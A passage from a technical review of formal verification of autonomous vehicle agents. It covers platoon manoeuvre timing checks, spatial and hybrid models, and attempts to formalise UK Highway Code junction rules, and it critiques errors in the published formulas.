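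Two further properties limit the duration of a manoeuvre. When a vehicle completes a join, its clock must read between 50 and 90 seconds, and when it completes a departure, between 30 and 50. These limits do not match the stated action times. The authors add up the stages of each manoeuvre, counting the leader's final confirmation of a departure as immediate. The table compares the result with the durations that would produce the printed limits:

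| Stage | Stated time (seconds) | Time that would fit the limits (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Joining: the member behind opens a gap | 5–15 | 15–25 |
| Joining: the newcomer changes lane | 15–25 | 15–25 |
| Joining: the newcomer closes up | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Joining: the member behind closes the gap | 5–15 | 15–25 |
| **Joining, total** | **30–70** | **50–90** |
| Leaving: the vehicle drops back | 5–15 | 15–25 |
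| Leaving: the vehicle changes lane | 15–25 | 15–25 |
| **Leaving, total** | **20–40** | **30–50** |

With the stated times, the fastest join would take 30 seconds, which is below the lower limit, so Uppaal should have reported a violation. The preprint has the same times and limits and does not explain the discrepancy. Both limits fit exactly if each change of spacing takes 20 ± 5 seconds, so the checked model probably used that figure. The authors published the model, and a certifier should compare its parameters with those in the article before relying on either.

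Even with corrected figures, the joining property does not guarantee that a vehicle joins within 90 seconds, because it applies only to joins that finish. A vehicle joining at the rear needs no gap, so under the published procedure it could finish in 20 to 40 seconds, below the property's lower limit. The formula makes no exception for this case, so the timing check presumably covered only joins in the middle.

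### Simulation, rovers and failed messages

The researchers tested the agent in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, using the same code that they checked with AJPF. These simulations exposed the missing plans for a failed lane change. Theorem 1 could not have revealed the problem, because it assumes the description of the vehicle is correct. Simulation tests that description, but only in the situations that arise during the runs.

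In the revised Uppaal model, a lane change can fail, but the spacing manoeuvres always finish on time. If the joining vehicle doesn't report success within the time limit, the leader orders the member behind the gap to close it and then accepts new requests.

This recovery is safe only because the model leaves out communication failure. In the model, a missing report always means that the newcomer has not completed its join. On a real road, the newcomer might already be in the gap when its report is lost. The leader would then order the vehicle behind to close an occupied gap, and safety would depend on that vehicle's sensors and distance controller. The authors rely on dissolving the platoon when communication fails, but the checked agent cannot do this.

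The team also tried the agent on Jaguar rovers, which are outdoor robots. According to a project post signed maryam (2017), a third rover controlled by an agent joined a leader and one follower. The post calls it the last rover in the line, so it apparently joined at the rear. If so, the test did not involve opening and closing a gap, which is the hardest part of the procedure to coordinate.

### Adding space to the model

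In the 2017 study, a human driver had to find room and change lane. The 2018 follow-up by Kamali and colleagues automated this step with a spatial controller, which uses reservations and claims instead of distances in metres. A vehicle's reservation is the road it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. The vehicle may also place a claim on space in a neighbouring lane, much like using an indicator.

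When the agent orders a lane change, the controller places a claim and checks whether it overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation. If it does, the controller waits for a limited time and aborts the manoeuvre if the overlap remains. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, so the vehicle holds space in both lanes while it moves across.

The researchers used Uppaal to check a leader and four vehicles with the new controller. They found that the system could never deadlock, or get stuck, and that vehicles could still join and leave. The limits of 50 to 90 and 30 to 50 seconds still held, because the wait for free space was included in the time already allowed for changing lane. They also confirmed that a vehicle never starts to move across while its controller detects a potential collision. This result depends partly on the simplified road model, in which a potential collision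 can arise only while some vehicle holds a claim.

In the 2017 model, lane changes could fail at random, to represent mistakes by the driver. In the 2018 model, they fail only when the space is blocked, so the model no longer covers a steering fault or an error in an empty lane.

The main safety property is that no two reservations ever overlap:

safe(e) ≡ □¬∃c: c ≠ e ∧ ⟨re(e) ∧ re(c)⟩

Here re(e) is the reservation of vehicle e, and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road in view". The authors proved this by showing that their controller is a special case of a more general one, which Linker had already proved safe in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. That proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that none turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation.

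Neither assumption is easy to meet on a motorway. Human drivers in nearby cars do not follow the claim protocol. The authors do not elaborate on the distance assumption, which is even harder to reconcile with platooning. A car at motorway speed needs dozens of metres to stop, but the preprint gives normal platoon spacing as about 5 metres. If each reservation includes the full stopping distance, the reservations in an ordinary platoon always overlap. The property makes sense for a platoon only if the stopping distance is measured relative to the vehicle ahead, which is also braking.

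Researchers still use spatial logic. The model checker in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) represents vehicles as in front of, behind, or to the left or right of one another. Its test cases include a vehicle safely joining a platoon, with platoon size, road length and duration set in advance.

### Distance, friction and control

The Liverpool models show whether the vehicles act in the right order and on time, but not how close they come to each other. Researchers have long used hybrid automata for that. As Kamali and colleagues note, Dolginova and Lynch used them in 1997 to study two platoons merging, and gave conditions under which the platoons never collide above a chosen relative speed.

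The strongest recent work of this kind is by Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, a Python-based tool that calculates every position and speed the vehicles could reach. Its compiler turns the agents' decision code into a hybrid automaton, and the authors prove that the two have exactly the same runs. This avoids the kind of manual translation used in the 2017 timing check.

In one of their tests, the first vehicle in a line brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and each follower brakes at the same rate when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. The safety requirement is that no vehicle comes within 1 metre of the one in front. The smallest gap that really occurs is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. The authors compared the gap that Verse could guarantee with the result from JuliaReach, an established tool:

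| Vehicles | Verse: time | Verse: guaranteed gap | JuliaReach: time | JuliaReach: guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 s | 11.13 m | 77.5 s | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 6.2 s | 7.70 m | 242.6 s | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 21.5 s | 4.26 m | 446.8 s | 11.97 m |

Verse is faster partly because it explores only the combinations of driving modes that actually occur, 11 of 81 for four vehicles. It is less precise because it stores a separate range for each position and speed and loses the connections between them, so uncertainty about one vehicle's braking time carries over to the next vehicle. The guaranteed gap shrinks by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. If that continued, Verse could guarantee only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles, and would fail to prove that a safe platoon is safe. The test has no leader, requests or lane changes, so it does not replace the check of the joining procedure.

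In *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) modelled a leader and three followers, including engine torque and tyre friction. They used a version of Uppaal that estimates probabilities by running many random simulations. Each simulation lasted 300 seconds, and one follower left the platoon after 60 seconds.

On dry asphalt, with a target spacing of 15 metres, none of 138 runs ended in a collision. The tool estimated the probability of a collision-free run as at least 97 per cent, which is far weaker than a proof that collisions never happen. On ice, with the same spacing and a lower torque limit, only 459 of 1,271 runs were free of collisions. The 2017 model could not have shown this danger, because vehicles in it always adjust their spacing on time.

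Other researchers have worked on the controllers, which the 2017 study left to control engineers. In *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies*, Rashid, Siddique and Hasan (2018) used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify conditions under which spacing errors shrink as they pass down the platoon. Their proofs assume identical vehicles, and also yield monitors that can detect a violation while the platoon is running. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) addresses the case where a vehicle merges ahead of a platoon. Its safety condition is that the distance between vehicles never falls below a fixed minimum, even while the platoon is adjusting.

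None of these studies checks a joining procedure with realistic communication failures. Bernardeschi and colleagues assume that messages arrive perfectly and instantly, although they designed their model so that users could add delays and lost messages.

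## Putting the rules of the road into an agent, 2013 to 2026

The platoon study checked a joining and leaving procedure that its authors had designed, but it did not check whether the vehicles obeyed traffic law. A car on a public road must also follow rules written for human drivers, much as the aircraft agents had to follow the Rules of the Air. In Britain these rules appear in the Highway Code, which uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice.

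Some of the same researchers had programmed British lane rules before the project began. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a paper that first circulated in 2013, describe an agent for motorway driving. It keeps to the leftmost lane, moves right to overtake, and then returns to the left. The property they proved with AJPF was

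□(D(car, change_right) ⇒ B(car, safe_right)) ∧ □(D(car, change_left) ⇒ B(car, safe_left))

where D again marks an action. The agent changes lane only if it believes the move is safe. This is not the lane rule, because a car that stayed in the right-hand lane for good would satisfy it. The researchers had a different purpose. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars do not collide if their controllers respect certain limits, and Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that lane rules and goals did not make the agent break those limits.

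### Rule 170 in English, logic and code

Gleifer Vaz Alves, of the Federal University of Technology in Paraná, Brazil, worked with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher on the main attempt to put the Highway Code into an agent. Their work began with a short workshop paper, *Formalisation of the Rules of the Road* (2018). The Verifiable Autonomy grant supported their next paper, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020). Their 2021 paper, *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, gives the fullest account. A later research council grant and the Royal Academy of Engineering funded it.

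They started with Rule 170, on entering a junction. In the version they used, drivers should watch out for other road users and give way to pedestrians who have started to cross a road the driver is turning into. Drivers should not cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely.

In simplified notation, the 2020 formula for this rule is

□(watch U (¬cross ∧ gap)) ⇒ ◇enter

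Here "watch" means the vehicle is watching for road users, "cross" means a road user is crossing, and "gap" means there is a safe gap. The paper's English explanation concludes that the vehicle may enter, but ◇enter means that it does enter at some point. The formula also omits the rule's central prohibition, so a vehicle that drove straight across in front of a pedestrian would satisfy it because the vehicle had entered.

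The 2021 paper uses two formulas:

□((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) ⇒ ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter))

□((watch ∧ cross) ⇒ give_way)

"May enter" still becomes "will enter", because p U q requires q to come true. The upper formula also requires the gap to last and the road to stay clear until the vehicle has entered, and the vehicle can control neither. If a pedestrian steps out and the car correctly waits, the formula is false. A vehicle that never watches for anyone satisfies both formulas, because each applies only while the vehicle is watching.

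A closer translation of the prohibition would be □(enter ⇒ (gap ∧ ¬cross)), which forbids entering too early without requiring the vehicle to enter at all. The 2020 paper gives a similar property in English as an example of a planned check. Such rules are difficult to translate because temporal logic has no operator for permission, unlike deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Alves and colleagues compare their work with a study of Queensland's overtaking rules by Bhuiyan and colleagues, who used a form of deontic logic that also resolves conflicts by giving some rules priority over others.

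To turn the 2020 formula into a Gwendolen program, Alves and colleagues treated it as a sequence of actions. The result of each action becomes a belief in the guard of the next. This produced five plans for the goal of entering the junction:

| The agent believes that | It then |
|---|---|
| it should watch a certain position | watches that position |
| it is at the junction | checks whether anyone is crossing |
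| it is at the junction and a road user is there | waits, gives way and checks again |
| it is at the junction and no road user is there | checks for a safe gap |
| it is at the junction, no road user is there, and there is a safe gap | enters |

The last plan is closer to the English rule than either version of the formula, because its guard requires both a clear road and a gap. However, the guards overlap. An agent that has found a gap also satisfies the guards for checking whether anyone is crossing and for checking the gap again, so its next action depends on how Gwendolen chooses between applicable plans. The authors did not model-check this program. In the 2021 version, each new piece of information triggers the next step, as in

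+safe_gap(S, T) : {B no_road_user(S, T)} <- enter

so finding a gap leads directly to entering.

### Mistakes in two other formulas

Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction marked with broken white lines. The junction may also have a "Give Way" sign. The 2021 formula, again in simplified notation, is

□((on_road ∧ enter) ∧ ((lines ∨ sign) ⇒ give_way))

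Because "and" joins the two halves, the vehicle must be on a road and entering a junction at every moment. A car driving between junctions makes the formula false. The rule needs "if" there:

□((on_road ∧ enter ∧ (lines ∨ sign)) ⇒ give_way)

The accompanying English explanation uses the word "when", so the "and" is probably a slip. The formula for Rule 171, on stop signs, has a misplaced □. As written, it applies only if a stop sign is present at the start, and it then requires the vehicle to enter the junction infinitely often.

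These mistakes do not invalidate the paper's model-checking results, because Alves and colleagues did not give the formulas to either model checker. They used the formulas as a guide to build a Uppaal model and a Gwendolen agent, then wrote 30 separate properties to check. The results therefore do not show that the agent satisfies the formulas.

### What the 30 properties establish

The work covers 3 of the Code's 14 rules on junctions. The Uppaal model contains one automaton for the vehicle, one for the junction, and three small ones for the traffic sign, the road user and the safe gap. Uppaal confirmed 18 properties, each in at most a hundredth of a second. The most important is that the vehicle never enters the junction while a road user is crossing. Six of the 18 repeat earlier properties with two or three road users instead of one. Another property requires the vehicle to enter eventually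 whenever the junction automaton signals that it may, so the change from permission to requirement also appears in the checked properties.

AJPF confirmed 12 properties of the agent's code in 6 to 10 seconds each. The best of them expresses the prohibition in Rule 170 correctly, in terms of belief:

□(D(av, enter) ⇒ (B(av, gap) ∧ B(av, no_road_user)))

The authors single out two others as verifying that the agent applies the right rules: 170 and 171 at a stop sign, and 170 and 172 at a give-way sign. The property for the stop sign is

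(B(av, sign) ∧ B(av, stopped)) ⇒ □G(av, enter_rules_170_171)

The property has no □ at the front, so its condition applies only at the start of a run, before the agent believes that it has stopped. The property therefore holds whatever the agent does later. The printed code supports this reading, because at a give-way sign the agent also adds the belief "stopped" but adopts the goal for Rules 170 and 172. The property would fail there if its condition applied throughout the run. The give-way property has the same form and the same weakness.

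In the printed plans, the agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it recognises the sign, without any action to brake or stop. Rule 171 requires the vehicle to stop behind the line, and none of the 12 properties shows that it does.

The checks were fast partly because the model is small. It has one agent on a grid of nine cells (described in the text as 9 × 9) and does not represent speed, trajectory or collision avoidance. The AJPF results cover one arrangement of three road users, only one of whom is in the vehicle's way.

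Unlike the platoon study, this work has no theorem that combines the results from AJPF and Uppaal. Alves and colleagues used the Uppaal model as a design for the agent and matched its parts to the code by hand. They call the two stages "loosely coupled" and see this as an advantage, because developers could implement the same design in another programming language. However, they acknowledge that they cannot verify the model and the code as a whole.

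In the Uppaal model, a vehicle that finds no safe gap waits and then looks for road users again, but in the printed code it repeats only the check for a gap and relies on its earlier belief that nobody is crossing. If a pedestrian stepped out in the meantime, the agent could enter without looking again. The AJPF property above would still hold in that case, unless something else corrected the agent's belief.

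### Safe gaps and unstated time limits

The Highway Code does not define how large a safe gap is, so drivers have to judge it. In 2020, Alves and colleagues used the term "safe gap" to cover several phrases in the Code, including those for any situation at a junction where a vehicle needs to take extra care. In the 2021 program, the environment model decides at random whether a gap exists, and nobody has specified the component that would make this judgement.

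In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) use a spatial logic in which a safe gap is a free stretch of road at least as long as a value called size. They don't set this value because it depends on the weather, the road surface and the vehicle's brakes.

The Code also leaves most times unstated, since its writers could assume that a driver will look and wait for a sensible period. The 2021 Uppaal model needed numbers, so its developers invented them. The vehicle watches for up to 3 time units, and its check for a gap comes 2 to 4 units after it starts watching. These limits are based on the number of directions a driver must check, which is two at a T-junction and three at a crossroads.

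Checking four of the Uppaal properties confirms that the model keeps to these limits. The paper concludes that the limits "were shown to be reasonable" and could become recommendations for machine-readable traffic rules. That conclusion is too strong, because the check shows only that the model obeys limits its designers put into it, and the model's time units do not correspond to seconds on a road. Alves and Schwammberger instead use unspecified limits, t₁ and t₂, in their timed-automata versions of Rules 170 and 171.

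### A separate adviser for each country

An agent with British rules built into its plans would need reprogramming to drive in France. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, propose keeping the rules in a separate program, RoTRA, which the car can query at any time. A manufacturer could then change the rules when the car crosses a border without changing the rest of its software, and a regulator could inspect the rules without seeing the manufacturer's code.

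The car sends the adviser its beliefs, its intentions and a context, which is either standard driving or an emergency. A rule r applies in a situation s if

beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s), intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s), and context(r) = context(s)

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The adviser collects the actions from every rule that applies and labels each one "must" or "should". For example, part of Rule 226 becomes the following line in the programming language Prolog:

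rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [], [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on])

The researchers analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand. They left out those that make no sense for an automated car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into parts, which gave 313 Prolog rules. A sample query took about a thousandth of a second.

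They tested the adviser with simulated cars at a traffic light, overtaking and turning right. One car followed all the advice and completed every task safely. Another, called "morally bankrupt", followed only instructions labelled "must". It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

Collenette and colleagues would fail this second car in a driving test, although they describe its driving as technically legal. That description is doubtful, because in another example their own adviser's list of "must" actions includes driving with care and showing consideration for others. They acknowledge that such duties are hard to define, so a program cannot simply carry them out. A car that obeys only the precise instructions may therefore be breaking the law as well as ignoring advice.

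The adviser also depends on what the car reports. If the car does not detect fog, the adviser does not apply Rule 226 or mention headlights. The paper assumes that the car reports truthfully, and cites Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests as a reason for caution. It does not check the rules for conflicts or include the order of priority in which a police officer's signals override a traffic sign. The work included no formal verification, but the paper suggests using AJPF to prove that a car's agent never ignores a "must".

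### Obeying the rules and driving safely

Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, question whether a vehicle that follows the rules of the road is always operating safely, especially among human drivers. Even a perfect proof that a vehicle follows the rules might therefore not prove that it is safe. They use the question "what is a 'lane'?" to show how hard it is to define a vehicle's behaviour in terms that people would understand. They also examine what could happen if automated vehicles applied two well-formed rules in mixed traffic.

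The Highway Code researchers do not answer this objection directly, but they accept much of it in their papers. In the 2021 paper, they state that their model does not cover collision avoidance. Collenette and colleagues note that the Code permits driving without headlights at night on a lit street, which would alarm other drivers. A car must therefore be free to do more than the rules require. They also argue that a driver may set aside nearly all the rules for a strong enough ethical reason, so their adviser only supplies information and the car's own software makes the decision.

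This is a sensible division of work, but it weakens the proposed proof. An agent cannot always obey every "must" if it sometimes breaks one to save a life. Its designers would have to state the exceptions precisely and include them in the property, as the aircraft researchers did when they let their agent turn left to avoid a collision. They would also have to define the emergency that justifies each exception, which would raise the same problems as defining "safe gap".

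### The Digital Highway Code and the law in 2026

In 2019 a group of engineers and academics that included Fisher proposed a Digital Highway Code, a public, machine-readable set of traffic laws and driving conventions. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) says the code should cover politeness towards other drivers and exceptions, such as when a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction or mount the pavement. Regulators would certify each vehicle for a particular set of operating conditions and version of the code.

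The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which review British law, had already raised the idea of a Digital Highway Code in a preliminary consultation. They also asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed speed limits or edge through pedestrians. According to Alves and colleagues (2020), the summary of responses described predicting every future scenario as impossible, and making developers prescribe a vehicle's behaviour for each one as neither desirable nor realistic. It also discussed a forum that would interpret vague terms and suggest additions to the Highway Code. In 2022, Alves and Schwammberger still described a Digital Highway Code as a goal.

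Parliament adopted a general standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that a vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". Safety and legality are therefore separate conditions, which fits Botham and Ellims's argument. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improving road safety overall.

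The government published a draft of these principles for consultation on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, counts ten principles and gives 9 September as the closing date. An official announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the expected behaviour under five themes: obeying traffic rules, vehicle control, responding to hazards, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The junction proofs mainly concern traffic rules and, to a lesser extent, interaction with other road users.

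The rules also change. Under a new version of Rule 170, in place by 2022, drivers should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross as well as those already crossing. This version appears in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022), which proposes checking recordings of simulated drives against questions derived from the Code. But its sample question about pedestrians is only whether one is in the road immediately in front of the vehicle.

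The 2021 Uppaal model also cannot represent a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, because a road user in it is either crossing or away from the junction. Covering the current duty would mean adding this case to the model and the agent, writing new properties and running both checks again.
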